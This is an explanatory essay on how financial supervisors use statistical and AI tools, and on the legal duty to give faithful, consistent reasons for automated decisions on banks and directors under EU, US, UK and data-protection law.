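# Explainability and consistency of automated decisions in financial supervision

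## What financial supervisors decide and which parts are automated

Financial supervisors apply financial rules to individual firms and people. For example, a supervisor decides whether a particular bank has enough capital to absorb losses, as legislators and rule-makers require. In some countries the supervisor is the central bank, and in others it is a separate agency, such as the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). The law gives each supervisor a public-interest mandate and powers over private businesses to carry it out. The mandate usually covers sound firms, financial stability, fair markets and consumer protection.

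Supervisors have used statistical models for decades, and many have started to try language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This technology, known as suptech (short for supervisory technology), lets a small staff read more documents and watch more firms. But a bank can fairly ask why a supervisor decided against it and why the supervisor treated a similar bank differently. An official who reached the decision by hand can usually answer, while one who took it from a model may be unable to unless the authority chose and used the model with those questions in mind.

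### The decisions one bank meets

Imagine a mid-sized bank, Aldermere, with €12 billion of loans. It needed a licence before it could open. Under international standards, the supervisor should assess at least an applicant's owners and governance, strategy and operating plan, internal controls and risk management, and projected finances (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 2026). Beyond numerical minimums such as starting capital, most of this assessment is qualitative.

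Aldermere then wants to appoint a new director, so the supervisor carries out a fit-and-proper assessment to check whether the person is suitable to run a financial firm. The supervisor also rates the bank every year, say from 1 (sound) to 4 (weak), on matters such as capital, liquidity and management. A poor rating can lead to a capital add-on, which is capital required above the legal minimum to cover risks particular to this bank. Suppose the add-on is 1.5% of risk-weighted assets (assets scaled by how risky each one is). If Aldermere has €8 billion of those, it must fund another €120 million with shareholders' money instead of debt.

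The supervisor has fewer inspectors than there are banks, so it also chooses which banks to visit. If the inspectors find that Aldermere failed to check its customers for money laundering, the supervisor may fine the bank.

Supervisory decisions differ in how visible they are to banks. A bank receives a formal letter when it is refused a licence or fined. But the choice to inspect one bank rather than another may never be disclosed outside the supervisor's planning meeting, although it determines which of the two can be fined.

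### Five degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, a program **sorts data**. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes one method in its report to the G20 governments, *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025). Central banks use "isolation forests" to find errors in very large data sets, such as those on derivatives trades. The algorithm splits the data repeatedly, and a record that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and may be a reporting mistake. Experts then review the suspicious records, and their corrections improve the algorithm. The Federal Reserve's LEX similarly finds relevant passages of text among millions of files. In Aldermere's data, a sorting tool might flag a €3 million loan that someone entered as €3 billion, but it would not judge the bank.

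A program that **raises an alert** goes further, because it directs staff to possible problems. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Bains, Conde and colleagues (2025), reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) uses language-processing tools to read fit-and-proper questionnaires and flag issues in them. Ellipse, a BIS project, matched company names in the news with supervisors' watchlists and flagged the relevant articles. In both cases a person still decides. But alerts can misdirect staff. The BIS notes that when banks monitor payments with simple threshold rules, it is not uncommon for 95% or more of the money-laundering alerts to be false alarms. Missed problems are harder to detect, since nobody may ever open the file of a firm that triggers no alert.

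Some models **compute a score**, such as early-warning models, which estimate how likely a firm is to get into difficulty, and ADAM, a Central Bank of Brazil tool that identifies borrowers on whom banks have understated their likely losses. Supervisors can then demand that the bank set aside more money against those loans. Scores can affect the market even when no decision follows. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from a financial-inclusion body housed at the World Bank, cites research on Brazil in which the central bank's suptech exposed inconsistencies in banks' risk reporting. The banks responded by tightening credit to weaker firms, although the supervisor had not told them to take less risk.

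There are fewer examples of programs that **draft a recommendation**. AISE, another BIS project and still under way in 2025, aims to help inspectors generate their reports. *The Global State of SupTech* (Amstad, 2026), a June 2026 speech by FINMA's chair, describes a tool that suggests which passages in a bank's documents deserve a closer look before an on-site inspection. The tool was then at the proof-of-concept stage. It does not recommend what FINMA should conclude, and Amstad treats this limit as a principle, saying that the tool never decides or acts on its own.

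At the highest degree of automation, the program **fixes the outcome**, meaning that its output takes effect as the decision or a formula converts it into one. The best-known case is the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which predate the current wave of AI. The Fed's own models project each large bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and a formula turns the result into part of the bank's capital requirement. None of the newer AI tools that the BIS, Bains and colleagues or Amstad describes works this way.

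No large survey has measured how often a model determines the outcome of a supervisor's decision, but figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance give an upper limit for AI. Of the regulators that answered for each task, 7 of 110 had fully deployed AI in fit-and-proper checks, 4 of 112 in screening licence applications and 5 of 108 in inspection processes. The share did not exceed 10% for any task. These counts include every use of AI within a task, even sorting files, so the share of authorities whose AI decides a licence application or an inspection finding must be smaller, and may be zero. The limit does not cover ordinary formulas, which few respondents would report as AI.

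That does not make automated supervisory decisions rare, because the term covers any decision whose outcome a model fixes or materially shapes, whether or not a person signs it. If the model proposes an add-on of 1.5% for Aldermere and the responsible official has accepted its last two hundred proposals unchanged, the model has in effect set the add-on, even though the official formally approves it.

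### Explaining a capital add-on

Several terms in this field sound interchangeable and are not. Aldermere's add-on helps to separate them.

Suppose the supervisor uses a formula in which every bank starts at 0.5%. The formula adds 0.04 percentage points for each percentage point by which commercial-property loans exceed 25% of the loan book, and another 0.4 points if the last inspection found weak controls. Aldermere has 40% of its book in commercial property and weak controls, so its add-on is 0.5 + (15 × 0.04) + 0.4 = 1.5%. This is an **interpretable model**, meaning a person can follow how each input leads to the output. The bank can check the sum and see that cutting property loans to 30% of the book would lower the add-on by 0.4 points.

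Suppose the supervisor replaces the formula with a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and gives it two hundred inputs. The new model may predict trouble more accurately, but according to the BIS, so many variables interact in such complicated ways that it becomes hard to tell which of them drive the result. Practitioners call such a model a black box. **Explainability** is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. A black box has little explainability by itself, but analysts can add some with an attribution method, which divides the output among the inputs. For example, the method might assign 0.6 of Aldermere's 1.5 points to property lending.

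Such an account can be clear but wrong. A **faithful explanation** describes what produced the output. If the forest's output depended mainly on Aldermere repeatedly filing its returns late, an explanation based on property loans would be plausible to a banker but not faithful.

**Transparency** concerns what the supervisor discloses, and to whom. Publishing every tree in the forest would not help Aldermere's board understand the 1.5%. If the supervisor kept the three-part formula secret, its own staff could still explain the result fully, but the bank would learn nothing.

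The **statement of reasons** is a legal document in which an authority gives the addressee of its decision the facts and legal grounds for it. The supervisor must give Aldermere one even if no computer was involved. An explanation of the model can supply some of the facts but not the legal grounds. For example, "Property lending contributed 0.6 points" doesn't identify the provision that lets the supervisor demand capital for that risk, or explain why this much is justified.

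All of these concern one decision, whereas **consistency** can be judged only by comparing several. It means that a supervisor decides similar cases alike, across firms and over time, and in line with its published policy and legal mandate. If another team gives a bank with the same loans and weak controls as Aldermere an add-on of 0.9%, both letters may read well, but at least one of the banks still has a grievance. Running one formula on both banks removes that discrepancy but does not ensure consistency with the mandate. If the state guarantees most of Aldermere's property loans and the formula has no input for guarantees, it will set the bank's add-on too high every year.

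### How far adoption has gone

Suptech in the broad sense is common. The Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) counts 164 authorities in 105 countries with at least one tool in operation. Its summary draws on a survey of 127 authorities in 97 countries, while the lab says the full report draws on 139 authorities in 100 countries. Among respondents, 75% in advanced economies had a tool in operation, compared with 58% in emerging and developing ones. Bains and colleagues repeat these percentages, though in a footnote they mistake the 164 authorities with tools for the number that answered the survey.

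For the 2025 edition, CGAP reports 197 authorities with live suptech tools in 140 countries. It puts the share of authorities with such tools at 85% in richer economies and 53% in poorer ones. The gap grew from 17 to 32 percentage points in a year, although a change in who responded could account for part of that. CGAP's highlights describe the 85% and 53% as shares for "AI-powered" suptech, but its main text makes clear that they refer to suptech of any kind.

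Supervisors use much of this technology for routine tasks. In a 2025 benchmark of 33 supervisory institutions, Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* found that 21 used suptech, nearly all of them to collect and check data.

AI is newer and the figures for it vary widely. In the Cambridge SupTech Lab's surveys, the share of authorities using generative AI, the kind that produces text, rose from 8% in 2023 to 19% in 2024. Another 2024 figure, 60%, combines the 33% doing initial research on AI tools with the 27% running pilots, so it doesn't measure adoption. A June 2025 stocktake by Jermy Prenio of the Financial Stability Institute, part of the BIS, cited by Bains and colleagues, found that 32 of 42 supervisory authorities (76%) were experimenting with generative AI, developing it or using it. That share is four times the lab's 19%, largely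 because it includes authorities that were only experimenting. Most of the uses were processing and reviewing documents and managing internal knowledge, all of which are at the lower degrees of automation.

*Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, from Central Banking, reports that 24.2% of institutions used AI for supervision in its 2025 benchmark and about three-quarters of 35 institutions did in 2026, with summarising the most common use. The sample is small, and the figures don't distinguish supervisors whose staff summarise reports with a chatbot from those that score banks with a neural network.

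The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026, as The Star reported in *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Of these, 48% were still exploring AI or barely using it, 33% were running pilots and 20% had gone further. Market surveillance was the most common use, with 31% of regulators piloting or deploying AI for it, compared with 15% for fit-and-proper checks. The World Bank found even less AI use in poorer countries when it surveyed 27 authorities in 2025. CGAP reports that none of the 17 African authorities in that survey had used AI in core supervision.

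The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, released its own suptech survey on 18 June 2026, according to the media release in Disruption Banking's *IOSCO publishes Report on Supervisory Technology (SupTech)* (2026). The 49 authorities that responded oversee more than 75% of the world's securities markets by value, but they answered in early 2025, as Starling Insights notes in *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026), so their answers were over a year old on publication. Amstad, who chairs IOSCO's suptech forum, reports that 91% gave efficiency and effectiveness a high or critical priority, while only 4% gave cutting staff the same priority. Most of the authorities' tools were only partly in place.

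Amstad adds that smaller authorities and those in emerging markets often move fastest. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found the reverse, with 31% of regulators in advanced economies scaling up AI and 9% elsewhere. The first survey covers suptech among securities regulators and the second covers AI among financial regulators of all kinds, but the conflicting results are still a reason not to rely on either ranking.

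Most deployments in 2026 follow the same cautious pattern. By June FINMA had a working dashboard that tracks the crypto holdings of the firms it supervises almost in real time, and was developing machine-learning tools to detect insider trading. AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, are the exception. Resch writes in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion article in American Banker, that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority uses agents to detect market abuse. S&P Global says only a handful of supervisors are testing agents, on low-risk tasks, but notes that about 28% of respondents to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey reported at least a pilot.

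### What supervisors regard as obstacles

When the Cambridge SupTech Lab asked authorities in 2024 about barriers to AI, over 60% named data protection, privacy and governance, and 54% named gaps in skills. The lab's summary does not list explainability among the leading barriers. According to Resch, 18% of authorities in the lab's 2025 survey cited black-box concerns as a major barrier, 8.8% cited ethical concerns or unintended effects on society, and 8.1% cited bias or discrimination.

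Resch suspects that authorities underreport these risks because they have no means of finding them. In the same survey, 37% had no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision, and only 6% carried out regular ethical audits. Another possible explanation is that authorities that use AI to validate data or summarise reports don't see these risks as barriers, because an unexplainable decision would rarely stop such a project.

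Survey answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 56% of regulators named opacity and lack of explainability when asked about the main risks of AI in finance, and half put algorithmic bias among their top five. Those answers concern the whole industry, including banks' own models. But supervisors also worry about their own tools when a survey asks about risks rather than barriers. The IOSCO respondents mentioned black-box opacity and unrepresentative data, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI's appetite for good data* (2026), though Amstad reports that cyber and data security came first.

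If the figures are low because AI is used mainly to sort files, they should rise as it moves towards decisions that a firm can contest. Licensing gives some support for this. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that AI use in licensing was among the lowest of any area. It suggests this may be because the criteria are too qualitative to give a model clear examples of good and bad applications, and because a refused applicant is likely to demand a clear explanation that a black box cannot provide.

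## Why supervisors must give reasons for their decisions

Financial supervisors in the EU, the United States and Britain must generally by law give reasons when they decide against a firm. This duty long predates their use of computers, and it serves several purposes. For some of these purposes, the supervisor need only explain the decision by giving the facts about the firm, the legal rule and how the rule applies to those facts. For others, the supervisor must also explain what its model measures, how the model weighs its inputs and when it tends to go wrong.

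### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Reasons let a firm contest a decision. Suppose Aldermere's supervisor justifies the 1.5% add-on by saying that commercial property makes up 40% of the bank's loans. If the true figure is 34%, Aldermere can object. Correcting the figure lowers the add-on under the three-part formula to 1.26%, which frees about €19 million of shareholders' money. Without reasons, Aldermere could only guess what to dispute. The EU's Court of Justice has held that reasons also let a person judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile (reproduced in EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Joined Cases C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P / Judgment*, 2021).

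An explanation of the decision is usually enough for a bank to prepare an appeal, but it must reflect the actual reasons for the decision. Otherwise, the bank may contest the wrong issue.

Courts depend on reasons too, because judges rarely redo a supervisor's technical assessment. The ECB refused Crédit Lyonnais's request to leave certain exposures out of its leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the refusal. In *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling because the General Court had substituted its own assessment for the ECB's. Judges can still check whether the supervisor got its facts right, considered the relevant factors and reasoned coherently, but only if it has explained its reasoning. Where the decision includes an amount of money, they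 also need to know how the supervisor arrived at it, which requires at least a partial explanation of the model.

Giving reasons also helps expose errors, though mostly errors about a single firm. Aldermere can spot a wrong figure for its own loans, but it cannot easily tell that the model overrates property risk at every bank, or that a rival's faulty data distorted the comparison. Finding such errors requires examining the model across many firms, which the authority's own staff can do without publishing anything. An official who has to write down why a bank deserves 1.5% may also notice that the figure is unjustified before sending the letter, though this benefit shrinks if a program drafts the letter as well.

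Reasons are also meant to make officials answer for the power that legislators delegated to them. An authority remains legally responsible for a decision however it was reached, but an official's signature isn't enough, because an official who can't tell when the model is unreliable has no basis for rejecting its proposal. Whoever decided that property loans count only above 25% of the book, and that guarantees don't count at all, also made policy for every bank. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparative study by the Italian administrative law professor Ferrari Zumbini, describes this as discretion that officials exercise in advance, through the algorithm's design. Holding anyone accountable for those choices requires an explanation of the model, although a parliament or an auditor may be better placed to use it than Aldermere.

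Finally, firms need to learn what to change. Aldermere's board can work out how far selling property loans would lower the add-on without seeing the whole model, as long as it knows how its own figures affect the result. One objection is that a bank told even that much could sell loans just before the reporting date and buy them back afterwards. This objection is strongest for inspection triggers and weaker for fines, which can't deter misconduct unless firms know what conduct leads to them.

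### The duty in EU law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of the right to good administration, and Article 47 guarantees effective review by a court. The courts assess whether the reasons are adequate separately from whether the decision was right, so they can annul a correct decision because the authority explained it badly.

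The ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. *L'État de droit dans l'union bancaire*, a commentary by the Brussels lawyers Claesens and Buyle, sets out the mechanism's procedural rules. Except in urgent cases, the ECB must hear a bank before deciding. It may rely only on objections that the bank has had a chance to answer. The bank may see its file, apart from confidential information, and the ECB must give reasons for its decision. A bank of Aldermere's size would normally deal with its national authority, which has a similar duty under national law and the general principles of EU law.

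Under these rules, a supervisor has to have an explanation of its model ready while the decision is still a draft. If a risk score first appears in the final letter, the bank has had no opportunity to comment on it, and the ECB would struggle to defend a decision that rests on it.

A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to check whether the decision complies with the rules on procedure and substance. The request doesn't suspend the decision, and the ECB is free to reject the board's opinion. The bank may also go straight to the General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Claesens and Buyle criticise the board for publishing none of its opinions. This also limits how much the board can improve consistency, because banks can't find out how the board treated earlier cases.

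### Crédit Agricole v ECB

The General Court first ruled on the ECB's fines in July 2020, and the rulings show how much explanation a calculated amount needs. Two years earlier the ECB had fined Crédit Agricole, a large French bank, €4.3 million and two of its subsidiaries €300,000 and €200,000. The banks had counted newly issued shares as Common Equity Tier 1, the highest-quality form of capital, without first getting the ECB's permission. The largest fine was about 0.015% of the group's annual turnover, and the law allowed up to 10%. (The court's press release has 0.0015%, apparently a slip, since it equates the €300,000 fine with about 0.001% of the same turnover.)

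All three banks sued, with the parent company bringing case T-576/18. None of them had complained about the reasons, so the court raised the matter itself. *The General Court delivers its first four judgments* (General Court of the European Union, 2020) explains that the ECB has wide discretion over the size of a fine, which makes procedural rights such as the right to reasons more important.

In its decisions, the ECB discussed how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how badly the bank had failed in its duties, and said it had taken mitigating circumstances into account. But it did not explain the method it used to turn these considerations into €4.3 million, or, as Claesens and Buyle note, how much weight it gave each one. Nor did it mention the size of the bank, which it told the court was particularly relevant. The judges concluded that they could not check whether the fines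 were effective, proportionate and dissuasive, as the law requires them to be.

The ECB tried to supply the missing explanation in court by saying it had measured each bank's size by its assets. The judges refused to consider this. They said a bank has a right to know the method without having to sue, and that the reasons should normally come with the decision. They added that the ECB could have given brief reasons if there had been a settled practice to refer to, but it had never imposed such fines before.

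The court annulled the three fines because the ECB had given too little detail about how it calculated them. It did not consider whether the fines were too high, and it upheld the findings that the banks had broken the rules. The banks appealed against the rest of the ruling, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the appeals in *Crédit agricole SA and Others v European Central Bank* (2021). That order confirms the ground for the annulment, citing paragraphs 144 and 156 of the judgment on the parent company.

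In March 2021, while the appeals were pending, the ECB published its *Guide to the method of setting administrative pecuniary penalties* (2021), which bases the amount of a penalty on the severity of the breach and the size of the institution. In July 2022 the ECB fined the parent company again and gave fuller reasons. According to the ECB's *Imposition of an administrative penalty on Crédit Agricole S.A* (2022), it rated the bank's misconduct "high", because the bank had carried on despite an explicit warning, and the impact "low". It classed the breach as "moderately severe" overall and counted its own later approval of the shares in the bank's favour. The new fine was €4,275,000, which was €25,000 less than the first only because of rounding.

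The duty to give reasons is more than a formality, even though four years of proceedings saved the parent company less than 1% of its fine. The court had not found the amount wrong, so there was no reason to expect a much lower one. But because of the ruling, every bank under ECB supervision can now read the method for setting fines in advance, and Crédit Agricole knows that ignoring the warning counted against it. The public notice still omits the arithmetic that leads from "moderately severe" to €4,275,000.

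As far as the court documents show, the ECB did not use a model, but a supervisor that did would face the same test. A letter that only listed the model's inputs would probably fail, as the ECB's decisions did, because it would give neither the method nor the weights. An attribution method could supply the weights, if its results are faithful to the model. The supervisor would also have to run it when making the decision and keep the result, because an explanation first produced in court comes too late.

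### What a bank may learn about its competitors

Aldermere may care less about its own 1.5% than about the 0.9% a similar bank received. To compare the two, it would need the other bank's data, but EU banking law generally lets supervisors disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify any bank.

The leading ruling on this conflict concerns the yearly contributions that banks pay into a rescue fund. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority that deals with failing banks, collects these contributions and adjusts each one for risk by comparing banks with each other. For each risk indicator, it sorts the banks into groups called bins, and a bank's bins help determine the multiplier on its contribution. Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, challenged its 2017 bill. The General Court agreed that the board should have given the bank enough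 information to verify the calculation, even if some of that information was confidential.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a lower standard, described in its *Annulment of the decision of the Single Resolution Board* (2021). An authority that demands money doesn't always have to provide every figure needed to check the amount, and it must protect competitors' business secrets. But secrecy must not make the duty to give reasons meaningless. A bank should therefore receive the calculation method and enough information to understand, in essence, how the authority treated its situation compared with other banks'. The board could have published the limits of each bin without revealing anyone's secrets, but it had not, and the bank won under the lower standard too.

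Suppose a supervisor sorted banks into bins by their property lending and told Aldermere that the seventh bin runs from 36% to 41% of the loan book. Aldermere, at 40%, can confirm that it belongs there and see that it would move down a bin if its share fell below 36%. But if each bin must hold the same number of banks, the limits depend on every bank's data, and Aldermere can't tell whether another bank's reporting error moved them. The court accepted this weakness, holding that a bank can still use its general knowledge of the sector to spot implausible figures, and that judges can demand the confidential data and keep it secret.

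The General Court has since applied the duty to give reasons to a figure that affected every bank. At the end of 2023 it annulled the 2021 contributions of six French banks and, once more, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg. Agence Europe's *General Court annuls Single Resolution Board's decision* reports that the board had not adequately explained the annual target, the total it divides among the banks. The court later annulled three more decisions for inadequate reasons, but kept them in force for up to six months while the board replaced them, according to Agence Europe's *General Court of EU annuls three decisions on bank contributions*. A supervisor that scores banks should expect similar questions about its model's general settings, such as the 25% threshold in Aldermere's formula, as well as each bank's own figures.

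Secrecy affects consistency more seriously than it affects the duty to give reasons. A bank can receive a lawful and accurate explanation of its own add-on and still be unable to find out whether the supervisor treated its rivals the same way, because only someone with access to all the files can check that.

### American and British law

In the United States, the duty comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions. The Supreme Court has developed this into a requirement of reasoned decision-making. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety, it held that an agency must examine the relevant data and rationally connect its findings to its choice. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have also judged an agency by the reasons it gave when it made the decision.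 If an American agency first explained its method in court, as the ECB did, the court would also refuse to accept the explanation.

The explanation can be short. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had rejected a group of applicants in a brief letter saying that the area did not need another bank. The Supreme Court called the explanation curt but found that it gave the decisive reason. It added that a court that finds the reasons inadequate should ask the agency for a fuller explanation rather than hold its own trial.

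American courts ask for more when an agency relies on a model. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about limits on lead in petrol, a federal appeals court held that the agency must explain the model's assumptions and methodology, and defend them fully if someone challenges them. That ruling concerned a general rule, so it applies only by analogy to a decision about one bank. In *FDIC v. Bank of Coushatta* (1991), another appeals court held that the Act did not allow courts to review orders to raise a bank's capital, because Congress had left those orders to the regulator's discretion. Under that ruling, a bank like Aldermere in the United States could have a poor chance of getting a judge to examine its add-on.

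English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts often require them as a matter of fairness, especially when a decision has serious effects. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a planning case, the UK Supreme Court held that the content of the duty should not, in principle, depend on the procedure used to reach the decision. On that reasoning, a public body would struggle to justify giving a less detailed explanation because it used a model.

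Financial firms in Britain get their right to reasons mainly from statute. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator must give its reasons in a warning notice and again in a decision notice before it imposes a penalty. After the decision notice, the firm may take the case to an independent tribunal. The firm may normally see the material on which the regulator relied, but the Act lets the regulator withhold files on other people's cases that it consulted only for comparison. A firm would need those files to show that it was treated inconsistently.

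### Do automated decisions need a different duty?

Some administrative lawyers think the existing duty to give reasons is sufficient. They distinguish a legal explanation, which connects the facts to the law, from a causal one, which describes the process that produced the result. A Danish parent who is refused compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child needs to know why the illness doesn't count as serious under the statute. Neither a list of the model's weights nor a scan of a caseworker's brain would explain that. On this view, authorities should hold people and machines to the same standard, and a black-box model is acceptable if an official can justify the result in ordinary language.

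These lawyers also propose a test in which a caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing who or what wrote it. The test would show whether a program can write adequate reasons, but a fluent program might pass by inventing reasons that had nothing to do with the result.

Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) examines EU bodies that use AI to inform decisions. It concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear, and that neither data-protection law nor the EU's AI Act, then a draft, filled the gaps.

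Ferrari Zumbini goes further, arguing that automation transforms the traditional guarantees. Access to documents, for example, achieves little if nobody can understand them, and complete disclosure can overwhelm readers with technical detail. She therefore wants authorities to give focused explanations of the system's logic. She adds two newer principles, human oversight and traceability (the ability of others to reconstruct how the system reached its result). In her comparison, legal systems as different as those of France, Italy and the Netherlands are moving from disclosing documents towards giving explanations that the people affected can follow.

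The rulings on bank fines and levies suggest that the two sides are closer than they appear. The comparison with a caseworker's brain works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an illness is serious, but less well for amounts. The General Court did not ask what the ECB's staff were thinking, but it insisted that the ECB's reasons cover its method and the bank's size. The Court of Justice asked the Single Resolution Board for the limits of its bins. Existing law therefore already requires a partial explanation of the model when a calculation determines what a bank must pay.

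The case for adapting the duty is strongest where an official's reasons can differ from the model's. The traditional duty rests on the assumption that whoever writes the reasons also made the decision. An official can write a sound legal argument about Aldermere's property loans without knowing that the bank's late returns produced its score, and neither the bank nor a judge could tell this from the letter. Danish law already requires reasons to be truthful, but this is hard to enforce without a record of what the model did. Traceability would provide that record without requiring the supervisor to send the bank the whole model.

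### FINMA's three principles

A few supervisors have stated a similar requirement for their own tools. In a speech in New York in December 2025, FINMA's chair explained that FINMA follows three principles it calls data, discretion and discipline (Amstad, 2025, *SupTech*).

The first is that data should inform FINMA's supervision without dominating it, because algorithms can't replace a qualitative assessment of matters such as a firm's governance. The second is that technology should improve human judgement, not replace it, which Amstad sums up as "no Robocop". She says that supervisory decisions must be explainable and justifiable, and that FINMA ensures this by keeping a human in the loop for all significant interventions. The third is that FINMA will continue to supervise by broad principles, even though fixed rules would be easier to program, because it wants to stay flexible and proportionate.

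These are commitments by the authority that a bank cannot enforce, and they can conflict. More discretion lets FINMA consider circumstances that a fixed formula would miss, but it also gives staff more to explain in each case. The General Court likewise held that the ECB's wide discretion over fines made adequate reasons more important. Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee adequate reasons, because that person may be unable to explain the model's output.

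According to Amstad, FINMA's enforcement tools search bank statements, emails and chat logs to reconstruct the order of events, so that specialists can support a ruling with evidence and defend it in court. A judge can read the same emails without understanding the search tool. FINMA also describes predictive tools for an earlier stage, which scan news and social media for possible misconduct. These are harder to check in this way. Their alerts prompt further investigation, and a firm investigated because of an alert would not necessarily learn what had triggered it.

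## Legal limits on automated decisions by public authorities

A supervisor's duty to give reasons applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. Other rules apply only when a program is involved, and in Europe most of these belong to data-protection law, which protects living people but not companies. Someone whom a supervisor keeps off a bank's board can therefore have stronger rights over the supervisor's use of a model than the bank has, even when the bank has far more money at stake.

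### A director refused

Suppose Aldermere nominates Maria Keller as a director and the supervisor finds her unsuitable. The ECB's *Privacy statement for the processing of personal data* lists five criteria for assessing a director: the candidate's experience, reputation, independence and available time, and the suitability of the board as a whole. To apply them, the ECB collects criminal records, financial details and information about relatives' ties to the bank. This is personal data, so data-protection law covers the assessment.

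Aldermere's national supervisor must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while the ECB must follow *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018), a parallel law for EU institutions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing Keller clearly has such an effect, because she can't take the job. The rule for EU institutions, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 24 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, uses the same words.

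Both laws make exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards. A supervisor has no contract with Keller, and she could hardly consent freely when the authority controls her career, so only the exception for legislation could apply. A national supervisor can rely on EU or national law, but the ECB needs EU law, and the regulation that gives the ECB its supervisory powers contains no such authorisation.

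Even where an exception allows fully automated decisions, an authority may not base one on sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The ECB's *Authorisations procedures as part of the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM)* (2026), a record of how it handles personal data in licensing and similar procedures, notes that information about spouses may reveal a person's sexual orientation, which is sensitive data.

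### When a score counts as the decision

A model would probably score Keller and an official would sign the refusal letter, since few supervisors would let a program send one by itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar division of labour in December 2023, when it first interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (SCHUFA, 2023) arose after a lender refused a woman a loan. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given the lender a poor score for her. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

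The court disagreed. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so they drew "strongly" on it, which made calculating the score itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally would not know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an authority can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

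Suppose Keller's supervisor scores candidates from 0 to 100, its officials refuse nearly everyone below 60, and she gets 52. Under the SCHUFA test, her score could count as the decision. But the argument about a gap in protection is weaker here, because the authority that refuses her also holds the information about her score.

The ruling fits better when an outside party produces the score. The ECB (2024) records that national authorities also process fit-and-proper data on its behalf. For licensing and similar procedures, its 2026 record lists outside sources such as credit registers and World-Check, a commercial database for screening people for financial-crime risks. If a vendor's automated score led to refusal in almost every case, the vendor would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

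The court did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough, and a percentage alone would not show whether officials were deferring to the model. If officials refuse 49 of the 50 candidates who score below 60, they may be deferring to it, or they may have read each file and reached the same conclusion. To show which, the supervisor would need records of how its officials decided.

In its privacy statement, the ECB says that it may use large language models and automate phases of its decision-making in fit-and-proper procedures, but promises that nobody will be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. After SCHUFA, an official's final signature doesn't guarantee that the ECB has kept this promise, because an earlier automated phase may already have determined the result.

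### The explanation Keller could demand

When Article 22 applies, the person affected may also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information the agency disclosed even suggested that she was creditworthy.

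The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In the terms used for supervisors' models, the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and clear enough to understand, so the agency could not meet its duty by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

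For example, Keller's supervisor might tell her that the insolvency of a company she once managed lowered her score by 15 points, and that she would otherwise have scored 67 and passed. If she had left the company two years before it failed, she would know what to contest.

The supervisor might also have marked her down because the board already has four former lawyers and nobody who understands computer security. Explaining this reason could reveal information about the other directors. The CJEU held that an organisation wanting to withhold other people's data or trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

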